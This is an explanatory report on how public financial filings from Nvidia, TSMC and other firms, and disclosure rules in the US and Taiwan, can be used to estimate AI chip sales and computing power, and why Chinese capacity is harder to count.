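# What corporate financial disclosure reveals about US-aligned and Chinese AI computing power

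## What do companies have to disclose, and how does that reveal computing power?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are trained and run in data centers on specialized processors called AI chips. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the US company Nvidia. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Huawei designs the Ascend series in China. The number and power of these chips limit how many large models a country's companies can train and how many users they can serve. No public register lists all the chips, so investors, researchers and foreign governments estimate the total largely from the financial reports that listed companies publish for shareholders.

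Estimating computing power from financial disclosures works fairly well for the United States and its suppliers, because most of the firms that design, make or buy AI chips in volume are publicly traded. It works less well for China, since Huawei, the country's largest AI chip designer, is not publicly traded and reports far less. This difference matters for proposals for an international agreement under which states would declare how many AI chips they have and check each other's declarations.

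### One chip, from designer to user

Nvidia designs its GPUs but owns no chip factories. It pays a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. For advanced AI chips, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. Memory makers, chiefly SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, supply stacks of fast memory. A packager, often TSMC, mounts the processor and the memory on one base. Server makers such as Supermicro in the United States or Hon Hai, Quanta and Gigabyte in Taiwan build the finished part into machines. The buyers are commonly hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta.

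Even then, the company that owns the chips may not be the one using them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, noted in an early estimate of chip ownership that OpenAI rents computing power from Microsoft, and Anthropic rents it from Amazon and Google.

Each of these sales appears in a company's accounts. The chip designer, the foundry, the memory maker and the server maker each report revenue from what they sell. The cloud company reports capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. An unlisted company that rents computing power from the cloud company generally does not have to publish accounts.

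A single chip appears in the accounts of its foundry, its designer and the customer that buys it. Analysts can't add the companies' figures together, because the price at each stage includes the cost of the stage before, but they can compare them. If a designer's chip revenue doubled while its foundry's sales and its customers' spending stayed flat, analysts would have reason to suspect a price rise or a mistake in their own assumptions.

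Chips that a company designs for its own use are harder to track. When Google installs a TPU in its own data center, it sells nothing to an outside customer, so it has no chip revenue to report. Analysts look instead at Broadcom, the listed US company that supplies TPUs to Google. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimates, builds its TPU series on Broadcom's fiscal quarters.

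### What US companies must file

A filing is a report that a listed company must give its securities regulator, which in the United States is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most US public companies file an annual report, the 10-K, and a shorter report, the 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters of their fiscal year. Analysts calculate fourth-quarter figures by subtracting the first three quarters from the annual total. According to the SEC's investor guide, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, the annual report must describe the company's products and markets, main risks, principal properties and financial results, with management's explanation of what drove those results. Anyone can read 10-Ks and 10-Qs for free in EDGAR, the SEC's online database.

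These rules exist to protect investors. Companies may not make materially false statements or omit material facts whose absence would make the rest misleading. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify each report, and an independent accountant audits the annual statements. SEC staff must review every public company's financial statements at least once every three years, though the SEC does not vouch for the figures. These safeguards give someone counting chips unusually dependable numbers, but the numbers are in dollars because investors want to know what the company earned. No general rule requires a chip designer to state how many units it shipped.

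A single revenue total would be of little use for estimating computing power, especially if the company also sells gaming hardware or advertising. Companies provide finer detail through segment reporting, under a standard written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that sets US accounting rules. An operating segment is a part of the business with its own financial information, whose results the company's top decision-maker regularly reviews. According to EY's *Segment reporting* (2026), a guide that reprints the current standard, a company must report a segment separately if it accounts for at least 10 percent of the combined revenue or combined assets of all segments, or if it passes a similar test on profit and loss.

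*Segment Reporting Under ASC 280*, from the accounting firm BDO, describes the aim of segment reporting as showing the business "through management's eyes". The divisions in the accounts therefore follow the way executives run the company, and two rivals may draw them differently. Large businesses can also fall below the thresholds for separate reporting. In a company whose segments together take in $400 billion a year, a chip unit could bring in $39 billion without meeting the revenue test. If executives do not review chips as a separate unit, chips are not a segment and the test does not apply to them.

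Some disclosure requirements apply to the whole company, however it divides its business into segments. The SEC's *Segment Reporting*, a 1999 release that aligned the agency's rules with the FASB standard, lists them. A company must report revenue from outside customers for each product or group of similar products, unless that is impracticable. It must also report revenue from its home country, from all foreign countries combined, and from any single foreign country that is material, and explain how it assigns sales to countries. That explanation matters for chips because they may be used far from the billing address.

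Under the same standard, a company must disclose the revenue from each outside customer that provides 10 percent or more of its total, and say which segment earned it, but it does not have to name the customer. The SEC long had a stricter rule, which required the name if the customer reached 10 percent and losing it would do the company material harm. The SEC explained in 1999 that investors need to judge the risk of relying on a particular buyer. In 2020 it replaced its fixed list of disclosure topics with a more flexible one, under which a company describes its dependence on key customers, including governments, where that is material to understanding the business.

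Chip designers' filings often identify a customer only by a label such as "Customer A", beside a percentage of sales. That customer may not be the chips' final owner. Nvidia's filings count the firms that buy directly from it, and Epoch AI observed that some of these, such as Supermicro, resell the hardware. A cloud company can get chips both directly and through resellers, so its share of a designer's direct sales may understate what it owns.

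Much of the most useful detail comes from outside the filings. After each quarter, most large companies hold an earnings call, where executives present the results and answer financial analysts' questions. No SEC form prescribes what the calls must cover. Executives use them to explain demand and supply, and occasionally give a shipment figure that no filing requires. Such remarks are irregular, though, and a company can stop making them.

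Companies may also stop having to report quarterly. In May 2026 the SEC proposed, in *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), to let companies file one half-yearly report in place of their 10-Qs. The law firm Fenwick notes in *SEC Proposal Would Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S* that these companies could still publish first- and third-quarter results voluntarily. The plan was still a proposal on November 24, 2026, and four Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated its benefits and understated its harms. If the SEC adopts it, analysts who estimate chip counts would have less regular and less detailed data, but big technology companies would probably still publish headline figures each quarter for their own reasons.

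### Taiwan's monthly figures

Taiwanese companies report more often. Listed companies must enter each month's revenue in an official online system, the Market Observation Post System, before the 10th day of the following month, according to a schedule of filing duties published by the Taipei City Government. The legal basis is Article 36 of Taiwan's Securities and Exchange Act. For companies that use international accounting standards, the figure is consolidated operating revenue, which covers the parent company and its subsidiaries.

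Monthly sales reports give outsiders early information about the middle of the supply chain. TSMC's January sales are public by about February 10, whereas a US company whose quarter runs from January to March files its 10-Q in late April or May. Server makers must report monthly too, and Gigabyte's *Monthly Sales* page directs investors to the official system. But each company's monthly figure is a single total, not broken down by product. TSMC's includes phone processors as well as AI chips, and Gigabyte's includes motherboards for home computers as well as AI servers. The totals are therefore better evidence of a change in the direction of sales than of the number of chips.

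The SEC's proposed half-yearly reporting option would not apply to foreign companies that do not file 10-Q quarterly reports, as the accounting firm Deloitte explains in *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*. TSMC, whose shares also trade in New York, is one of these companies, so the change would not affect its reporting.

### From revenue to computing power

The basic method is a division:

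chips sold = AI chip revenue ÷ average selling price

The average selling price is the revenue from a product divided by the units sold. Suppose a designer reports $40 billion of data center revenue in a quarter, and an analyst estimates that a fifth of it came from networking equipment. That leaves $32 billion from chips, which means the designer sold 1 million chips if the average price was $32,000, or 800,000 if it was $40,000.

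The revenue comes from a certified report, but the price it is divided by usually comes from press reports and industry analysts, so most of the uncertainty is in the price. In its early estimate, Epoch AI put the price of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, between $20,000 and $40,000, a range that can double or halve the answer on its own. It estimated that roughly 3 million H100s or their equivalent were sold between the start of 2022 and mid-2024.

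Revenue is also hard to convert into computing power because one revenue line may cover several chip models, and the designer seldom discloses how much each contributed. The resulting error is limited if buyers pay about the same for a given amount of computing power across models, because a cheaper chip then provides proportionally less of it. The error is larger when a model doesn't fit that pattern, as with the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for sale to China under US export controls.

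Under US accounting rules, Nvidia can book a sale only once it has delivered the chips, so its revenue reflects deliveries rather than orders. A delivered chip may still wait weeks or months to be installed in a working data center.

A new chip can do several times the work of an old one, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, which express computing power as a multiple of one H100. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic now common in AI, by the H100's peak rate. Google's seventh-generation TPU scores about 2.3, so 1 million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These ratios are based on specifications, and real performance can differ. Using 16-bit operations instead would change the ratio for some chips but make little difference for most.

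Sales are the computing power that changes hands in a period, while the compute stock is the total computing power of the AI chips that exist at a given date. If a company with no AI chips takes delivery of 1 million H100s in one year and 1 million seventh-generation TPUs in the next, its purchases in the second year come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents and its stock at the end of that year to 3.3 million. Sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments make up most of the world's stock. Epoch AI therefore introduces little error by starting its records in 2022 for Nvidia, and later for the others, and by not deducting chips that owners have retired. At the launch of the database, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and sales since then have raised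 it.

### What "US-aligned" and "one-sided" mean

"US-aligned" covers US chip designers and cloud companies and their suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea. The term describes who makes and finances the chips, not where they end up. Some go to buyers in Europe or the Gulf. Nvidia has also sold some to China, and those chips count as Chinese computing power even though an American filing records the sale.

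Disclosure is "one-sided" because anyone, in Beijing or Washington, can use documents that companies must publish by law to make a reasonable estimate of US-aligned production and a rougher one of ownership. The central document for estimating the Chinese side would be a set of Huawei segment accounts with the safeguards of a 10-K, but Huawei publishes no such accounts. "One-sided" refers only to what companies publish, and intelligence agencies on either side may know much more.

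The difference is one of degree. Several important Chinese firms, including the foundry SMIC, the chip designer Cambricon and the cloud company Alibaba, are publicly listed and publish regular accounts. On the US side, the government runs classified computers that no company describes to its shareholders. Chip designers' reported revenue presumably includes sales of some of the chips in those computers, but it doesn't show where the chips went.

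## How many chips can be counted from Nvidia's reports?

Nvidia sells more AI chips than any other company, and its accounts are the best single source for counting them. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data center products. It did not publish the number of chips it sold. Outsiders can estimate that it sold 1.2 to 1.5 million chips over three months in the spring of 2026, but later quarters are harder to estimate because Nvidia has since switched to less useful revenue categories.

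### Epoch AI's revenue model

Epoch AI has published the most detailed model of Nvidia's sales, along with its code. The model starts with the revenue of Nvidia's Data Center division, which excludes gaming cards and chips for self-driving cars. Nvidia used to split this revenue into compute (processors and the equipment sold with them) and networking (the cables and switches that join chips into clusters). Epoch AI uses the compute revenue and mostly ignores the networking revenue.

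| Period | Data center revenue | Compute revenue | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2022 – Jan 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion | 75% |
| Feb 2023 – Jan 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion | 82% |
| Feb 2024 – Jan 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion | 89% |
| Feb – Oct 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion | 84% |
| Feb – Apr 2026 | $75.2 billion | $60.4 billion | 80% |

Nvidia's compute revenue includes income from renting out computing power and selling AI software, as well as from selling chips. Rentals and software brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion in compute revenue in 2024, so Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounts for 95 to 99 percent of that revenue.

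The model then divides the revenue among chip generations. Nvidia's main AI chip was the A100 until late 2022, followed by the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and then Blackwell (the B200 and B300). Shipments of the next generation, Vera Rubin, began in August 2026. Nvidia does not regularly publish sales by chip, but its executives describe the mix on earnings calls. They put Blackwell revenue at $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, and at nearly 70 percent of compute revenue in the next quarter. By October 2025 the B300 made up two-thirds of Blackwell revenue. Epoch AI estimates the mix where executives gave no figures, and it groups chips whose sales Nvidia never reported separately, such as the H100 and H200.

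Finally, the model divides each generation's revenue by a price. Epoch AI sets this price at $10,000 to $15,000 for the A100, $22,000 to $35,000 for Hopper chips, depending on the year, and $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200 in its most common form.

The B300's price range, $38,000 to $49,000, is based on less direct evidence. Nvidia's customers mostly buy Blackwell chips in racks of 72. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a B200 rack cost $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, while the bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Part of that money pays for networking or goes to other suppliers, so Epoch AI chose a lower range for the B200. It then added 10 to 20 percent for the B300, mainly because the newer chip has more memory. Apple reportedly paid more, $51,000 to $55,000 per chip for whole racks, but it buys far fewer AI chips than a hyperscaler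 and probably gets a smaller discount.

### One quarter worked through

Nvidia last included compute revenue in its results announcement for the quarter from February to April 2026. Nvidia (2026) reported $60.4 billion for compute and $14.8 billion for networking. If 97 percent of the compute revenue came from hardware, that is $58.6 billion. Suppose all of it came from B300-class chips:

- $58.6 billion ÷ $49,000 = about 1.2 million chips
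- $58.6 billion ÷ $38,000 = about 1.5 million chips

The count depends most on the price. Raising the hardware share from 95 to 99 percent increases the count by 4 percent, while lowering the price from the top of its range to the bottom increases it by 29 percent. The true price may also lie outside the range, since the price evidence dates from 2025. If Nvidia's customers paid on average what Apple reportedly paid, the count would fall to about 1.1 million.

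The next most important assumption is that every chip was a B300. At a mid-range price, $58.6 billion buys 1.36 million B300s. If a fifth of that money went to Hopper chips instead, at about $26,000 each, the count would be about 1.54 million. But Hopper chips are older and weaker, so total computing power would rise much less than the count, if at all.

### How the model compares with Nvidia's own figures

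In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave rare unit figures. He said that through October of that year, excluding sales to China, Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, worth $100 billion, and 6 million Blackwells.

The second number, 6 million, needs to be halved because, according to Epoch AI, Huang was counting dies. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and each Blackwell chip has two of them joined in one package, so 6 million dies make 3 million of the chips that customers buy and that price reports refer to. The revenue figures support this reading. Six million complete chips at $33,000 each would have cost $198 billion, but Nvidia's compute revenue from February to October 2025, plus the $11 billion of Blackwell sales in the previous quarter, comes to $122 billion.

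| Generation, excluding China | Model | Nvidia's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

The combined chip count is very close, but only because the two errors offset each other. A Blackwell chip is much more powerful than a Hopper, so a model that counts too many Hoppers and too few Blackwells will still understate total computing power.

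Epoch AI offers several possible reasons for the shortfall in Blackwell chips. It may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, or the Blackwell prices it used may be too high, particularly if customers bought more of the cheaper versions than it assumed. Rounding is not enough to explain the gap, because 2.54 million chips would be 5.1 million dies, which would round to 5 million rather than 6 million.

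The Hopper result is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because Epoch AI had already seen Huang's number when it set its prices. It cites that number as one reason for raising its Hopper price ranges for 2024 and 2025 above what press reports suggested. The model implies about $126 billion of Hopper revenue. At $25,000 a chip, the average implied by Huang's figures, that would be 5 million chips, a quarter more than the disclosed total. The revenue estimate is therefore hard to reconcile with the disclosure, and the adjusted price hides some of the disagreement. The model's estimate for Blackwell, which is the better test, was off by 15 percent.

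Both comparisons also leave out the chips that Nvidia made for China, which brought in around 15 percent of its sales while exports were legal. Reuters reported in February 2025 that analysts thought Nvidia had shipped about 1 million of one such chip, the H20, in 2024 for more than $12 billion. That is consistent with the price of $12,000 to $15,000 per card in other press reports.

Huang gave these figures voluntarily, and a successor may not. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Huang's resignation as chief executive was announced on November 12, 2026. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, is filling the post for now. In the first results under Kress, Nvidia gave neither a comparable shipment figure nor an average price for its Vera Rubin systems, which use its newest chips, according to Blackwood (2026) in *Nvidia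 third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*.

### What the filings show about buyers

Nvidia's filings show how much its largest direct customers buy but do not name them. For example, if a filing attributed 20 percent of revenue in the October 2026 quarter to "Customer A", that customer would have bought about $23 billion of products. It might have bought them for its own data centers or, if it was a server maker, to fill orders from several cloud companies. Nvidia does not have to use the same letter for the same customer in later filings.

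The filings also break revenue down by the country where the customer is headquartered. This makes Taiwan look like an enormous market for AI chips, because so many server makers are based there. Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of its data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan served end customers in the United States and Europe. Adding that revenue to Nvidia's direct sales in those regions gives a rough figure for US and European demand. The other 24 percent could have gone anywhere else, including Taiwan. The corrected figure still reflects where buyers are based, and they may install the chips in other countries.

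The best recent figure for sales to China comes from Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August. Kress said that H200s shipped to customers based in China, under US export licenses, made up less than 1 percent of data center revenue for the quarter. (Nvidia's fiscal year 2027 ends in January 2027.) One percent would have been $890 million. Epoch AI uses a price of $22,000 to $30,000 for Hopper chips in 2025, which would put the quarter's legal sales to China at about 40,000 chips at most. Nvidia's forecasts assume no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centers. None of these figures covers smuggled chips, which Nvidia would have recorded as sales to someone else.

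Nvidia sometimes names a buyer when it has a deal to announce. On the same call, Kress announced that Amazon's cloud business would deploy 2 million more GPUs over the two years to July 2028. That averages 250,000 a quarter, or between a sixth and a fifth of the estimated output for the spring of 2026. Kress did not specify whether "GPU" meant a whole chip or a die, a distinction that had already caused confusion over Blackwell. The hyperscalers' own accounts are a better guide to who ends up owning the chips.

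### The change of categories in 2026

In May 2026, Nvidia replaced the breakdown that the revenue model depends on. It now divides its business into Data Center and Edge Computing, which covers PCs, game consoles, cars and robots. It splits Data Center revenue by type of customer instead of type of product. The "Hyperscale" category covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. The "AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise" category covers all other data center customers, including national AI projects and "neoclouds", newer companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that specialize in renting out AI chips.

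The May announcement still gave revenue for compute and networking, labeled as the "previous sub-markets". In August, Nvidia (2026) reported only the data center total of $89.0 billion, and on the call that followed, Kress said networking revenue had grown 18 percent from the previous quarter but gave no dollar amount. The November announcement had no compute figure either. Nvidia has therefore dropped the split from its headline results, and anyone working from the announcements alone now has to estimate compute revenue. The split may still appear in the 10-Q, which has room for detail that a press release omits, and the accounting rule on revenue from groups of similar products still applies to Nvidia, so an analyst should look there first.

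The new categories give outsiders at least a rough idea of who buys from Nvidia, while the old ones showed only what it sold. In the October 2026 quarter, Hyperscale brought in $60.1 billion and the other category $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's SEC filing. The boundary between the two is blurry, however, because hyperscalers also rent capacity from neoclouds and so use some of the chips counted in the second category.

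Nvidia has already changed which companies it counts as Hyperscale once. It first reported Hyperscale revenue of $37.9 billion for the April 2026 quarter, then restated it three months later as $43.1 billion. Nvidia explained that it had moved one company into the category because that company's business model had changed. It revised all the earlier quarters to match, and total data center revenue stayed the same. Hyperscale revenue for the July quarter was $48.7 billion, up 13 percent from the restated April figure but 29 percent from the original one.

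Because only one company moved in the restatement, subtracting the old series from the new one also gives the revenue that Nvidia associates with that company in each quarter, which Nvidia may not have intended to disclose.

| Quarter ended | Hyperscale, first published | Hyperscale, restated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $17.6 billion | $22.3 billion | $4.7 billion |
| July 2025 | $23.9 billion | $24.2 billion | $0.3 billion |
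| October 2025 | $30.3 billion | $35.1 billion | $4.8 billion |
| January 2026 | $33.8 billion | $42.2 billion | $8.4 billion |
| April 2026 | $37.9 billion | $43.1 billion | $5.2 billion |

Nvidia did not name the company. The buyer's purchases are large and uneven, as one would expect from a firm that builds a few very big data centers and fills each one at once. If four-fifths of the $8.4 billion was for compute, it would have paid for about 140,000 to 180,000 B300-class chips in one quarter. Comparing two versions of a one-page table revealed these purchases, but most buyers' orders never become visible this way.

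### Estimating the latest quarters

Without a published compute figure, the estimates for the summer and fall of 2026 must also assume how data center revenue splits between compute and networking. The missing figure leaves only a small gap for the July quarter. If networking grew by 18 percent from $14.8 billion, it reached about $17.5 billion, which leaves $71.5 billion for compute, or 80 percent of data center revenue, the same share as in April.

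For the October quarter, the simplest assumption is 80 percent again, which gives about $86 billion. The share has ranged from 75 to 89 percent since 2022, which would give $81 billion to $96 billion. Losing the split therefore adds several percent of uncertainty to the count, less than the price range does.

| Quarter ended | Data center revenue | Compute revenue | B300-class chips at $38,000 to $49,000 |
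|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $60.4 billion (published) | 1.2 to 1.5 million |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | about $71.5 billion (derived) | 1.4 to 1.8 million |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | about $86 billion (assumed) | 1.4 to 1.8 million, plus Vera Rubin |

Vera Rubin costs much more than Blackwell, so it needs separate treatment. Kress told investors on the November call that it brought in nearly $20 billion in the October quarter (Chinese translation in 东方财富网, *英伟达财报电话会*, 2026). The table leaves that revenue out of the October chip count because there is no reliable price to divide it by yet, and treats the rest as before.

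Nvidia's estimates of revenue per gigawatt offer another way to measure how much computing power it sells. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. On the August call, Nvidia estimated that it could earn about $18 billion per gigawatt of data center capacity with Hopper, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. At those rates, $20 billion of Vera Rubin sales would equip half a gigawatt, and the other $88 billion or so of data center revenue would equip about 3.5 gigawatts of Blackwell, for a total of 4 gigawatts in the quarter. The true figure is probably higher, because these amounts are what Nvidia calls its "revenue opportunity", and a customer who buys the networking equipment elsewhere spends less with Nvidia per gigawatt.

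Kress also described a planned site in Ohio for OpenAI, with 4.25 gigawatts of capacity and room for approximately 1.5 million Nvidia GPUs per generation. That is about 2.8 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the power for everything else in the building. At the same ratio, half a gigawatt would hold around 175,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, which would bring the October total to between 1.6 and 2 million chips. This estimate is rough because it applies a planned site's ratio to machines already delivered elsewhere.

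Compute revenue is becoming a less reliable measure of AI chips. Nvidia has begun selling its Vera CPU, a general-purpose processor rather than an AI chip, on its own. Revenue from Grace, the previous CPU, exceeded $5 billion over the year to July 2026, and Kress expects CPU revenue to more than double in the next fiscal year. Another new product, the Groq 3 LPX, is a rack of chips designed to run AI models very quickly. These do count as AI chips, but their price and performance are unlike those of any GPU. A model that attributes all compute revenue to GPUs will overcount them, and the error will grow unless Nvidia reports the new products separately.

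### What Nvidia has ordered from its suppliers

Revenue shows what Nvidia has already delivered, while its supply commitments are the most useful figure for what it expects to deliver. These are the amounts it has promised to pay suppliers for components and manufacturing capacity. They stood at $119 billion in the spring of 2026 and $279 billion in the summer. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that they had reached $390 billion by November. Press coverage also mentions a total of $540 billion, but that figure also includes commitments to customers, so it is not a guide to chip production.

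Nvidia's commitments equal nearly two years of production costs at the level its forecasts imply for fiscal 2028, although it will spread the payments over a longer period. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* gives a fourth-quarter revenue forecast of $130 billion, which would bring the fiscal 2027 total to about $424 billion. Nvidia expects revenue to grow by another 75 percent in fiscal 2028, to around $740 billion, and to keep 72 to 73 percent of that after production costs, which would put those costs at about $200 billion. In August, when the commitments totaled $279 billion, Kress told analysts that the largest parts fell within the first three years and that these orders were one reason for confidence in the growth forecast.

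A shortage of parts currently limits Nvidia's sales. Kress reported that customers' plans pointed to revenue doubling in fiscal 2028, but that Nvidia forecast less because it could not get enough parts. During such a shortage, Nvidia's orders to suppliers are a better guide to future chip output than customers' orders to Nvidia.

These commitments are an imperfect guide to the number of chips, though, because part of the increase reflects higher prices. Jon Peddie Research quotes Kress as attributing the jump from $119 billion to $279 billion primarily to purchases of memory, which had become scarce and much more expensive. If the price of memory doubles, so does the commitment needed to buy memory for the same number of chips. The growth forecast has a similar weakness. Nvidia is raising its own prices from February 2027, and each Vera Rubin chip brings in more money than a Blackwell, so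 75 percent more revenue will mean a smaller increase in the number of chips. Analysts can judge physical volume better from the companies that make the parts, above all TSMC.

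## What do TSMC and other suppliers reveal?

TSMC makes most US-designed AI chips, so its accounts can be used to check Nvidia's figures. They also cover chips from companies such as Google that report no chip sales. But TSMC does not name its customers in its results or list AI chips separately in its quarterly breakdowns.

### Monthly and quarterly revenue

TSMC publishes its monthly revenue before its other financial results. TSMC (2026) announced on September 10 that its August revenue was 514.8 billion New Taiwan dollars (NT$), up 53.3 percent from a year earlier.

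September's figure brought TSMC's third-quarter revenue to NT$1,494 billion, 2.3 percent more than analysts had expected, 권 (2026) reported on October 8 in *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아*. The same day, Business Standard's *TSMC Q3 revenue surges 50% to $46.71 billion, beats market forecast* (2026) gave the equivalent in US dollars, which was within $10 million of the figure TSMC published a week later. Nvidia did not report results for an overlapping quarter until November 17.

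A single month's revenue is a poor guide to AI chip output. TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026) lists NT$401 billion for January, NT$318 billion for February and NT$415 billion for March, a swing that probably reflects the timing of shipments more than demand for AI. Exchange rates can also distort growth figures. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reported that third-quarter revenue rose 50.9 percent from a year earlier in Taiwan dollars but only 41.2 percent in US dollars.

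TSMC's quarterly results break down revenue by manufacturing process, product type and the region where the customer is based. The table combines figures from TSMC's July call, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the October call.

| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $40.2 billion | $46.7 billion |
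| 2-nanometer process | 3% | 8% |
| 3-nanometer | 30% | 33% |
| 5-nanometer | 33% | 28% |
| 7-nanometer | 11% | 10% |
| High-performance computing | 66% | 68% |
| Smartphones | 22% | 21% |

Processes are named in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Each process's share of revenue is useful because outsiders usually know which process a chip uses. heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* explains that TSMC counts Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 chips in the 5-nanometer generation. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips use a 3-nanometer process. Between the two quarters, 5-nanometer revenue stayed about flat in dollars while 3-nanometer revenue grew by more than 25%, as one would expect while Nvidia moves from Blackwell to Vera Rubin.

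Phone chips weaken this evidence. Apple and MediaTek also use the 3-nanometer process, and 2-nanometer revenue roughly tripled in the quarter when Apple launched iPhones with a 2-nanometer processor. If Apple moved orders from 3-nanometer to 2-nanometer, AI chips may have taken over more 3-nanometer capacity than the totals suggest. The process percentages also apply only to revenue from wafers, the silicon discs on which TSMC makes chips. Multiplying them by total revenue, which includes packaging, overstates revenue from each process.

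High-performance computing, TSMC's largest product category, brought in about $31.8 billion in the third quarter. This is a loose upper limit on the company's revenue from AI chips, because the category also includes ordinary server and PC processors and network switch chips.

TSMC's regional revenue breakdown is the least useful for counting AI chips. North America was by far the largest region in the third quarter of 2025, according to the investment research firm Zacks, but that region includes Apple's phone chips as well as Nvidia's GPUs. The figure for China also can't be used to detect orders placed through intermediaries, such as those for the TSMC dies that reached Huawei.

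### AI accelerators

TSMC's executives also estimate how much of its revenue comes from "AI accelerators". On the January 2025 earnings call, they defined these as the GPUs, custom AI chips and high-bandwidth memory controllers that data centers use to train or run AI models. High-bandwidth memory is fast, stacked memory mounted beside the processor. The definition excludes CPUs, network chips and phone processors with AI features.

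TSMC said on its January 2026 earnings call (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026) that AI accelerators made up a "high-teens percent" of its 2025 revenue. Total revenue was $122 billion, so if "high-teens" means 17 to 19 percent, accelerators brought in $21 billion to $23 billion. The broader high-performance computing category brought in 58 percent, or about $71 billion. Counting that whole category as AI chips would overstate AI chip revenue about threefold.

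The January share is now out of date. In January, TSMC expected AI accelerator revenue to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage each year from 2024 to 2029. When an analyst asked for an update on TSMC's July call, chief executive C.C. Wei said growth was "stronger than what we said before" but would not give a number. TSMC also raised its forecast for total revenue growth in 2026, from close to 30 percent in January to about 44 percent in October.

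The analyst also asked whether the definition included chips for AI agents, which need many CPUs as well as GPUs. Wei did not answer that part. Adding CPUs to the definition would make the reported share jump even if TSMC made no more AI chips, so anyone comparing two years would need to check that the wording had stayed the same.

### Comparing Nvidia's costs with TSMC's sales

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the October 2026 quarter, with a gross margin (the percentage of revenue left after paying for production) of 74.8 percent. The other 25.2 percent, about $29.2 billion, was the cost of what it sold, a figure that can be compared with TSMC's. Most of that cost is for silicon, memory, packaging and assembly.

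Nvidia doesn't publish how much of a chip's production cost is memory, but Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough calculation. A B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, within a range of $5,700 to $7,300, and high-bandwidth memory costs $10 to $20 per gigabyte. At $15 per gigabyte, the B200's 192 gigabytes cost about $2,900, which leaves about $3,500 for the dies, packaging and other parts. The B300's 288 gigabytes cost about $4,300 at the same price. If the rest of the chip costs the same as in a B200, a B300 costs about $7,800 to produce.

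The revenue model and the estimate for Vera Rubin together gave a range of 1.6 to 2 million chips for the quarter. The figure in the table is the midpoint, 1.8 million, with every chip counted as a B300.

| Part of Nvidia's costs | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Dies, packaging and other chip parts | 1.8 million × $3,500 | $6.3 billion |
| High-bandwidth memory | 1.8 million × $4,300 | $7.7 billion |
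| Everything else | Remainder | $15.2 billion |

"Everything else" includes CPUs, network switches, circuit boards, rack assembly, gaming chips and the extra cost of Vera Rubin. Some of this money also goes to TSMC, which makes CPUs and other processors for Nvidia. The $6.3 billion estimate covers only Nvidia's spending on AI chips, excluding memory, so its total bill from TSMC could be considerably higher.

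TSMC's April–June quarter is the better match for Nvidia's August–October quarter, because most of the chips that Nvidia sold in those months probably came from wafers that TSMC had sold in the spring or early summer. TSMC had 82 days' worth of inventory in the third quarter, which suggests that it holds materials and unfinished wafers for nearly three months before a sale. After TSMC sells the wafers, suppliers have to package and test the chips and build them into servers or racks.

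TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing was about $26.5 billion in that quarter. If AI accelerators made up the same fraction of the category as in 2025, they accounted for $8 billion to $9 billion across all designers. Nvidia's $6.3 billion fits within that total but leaves only about $2 billion for Google, Amazon, AMD and others. That looks low, most likely because AI accelerators have grown faster than the rest of the category, as Wei implied in his July answer. Using the July–September quarter instead would raise the AI total by a fifth.

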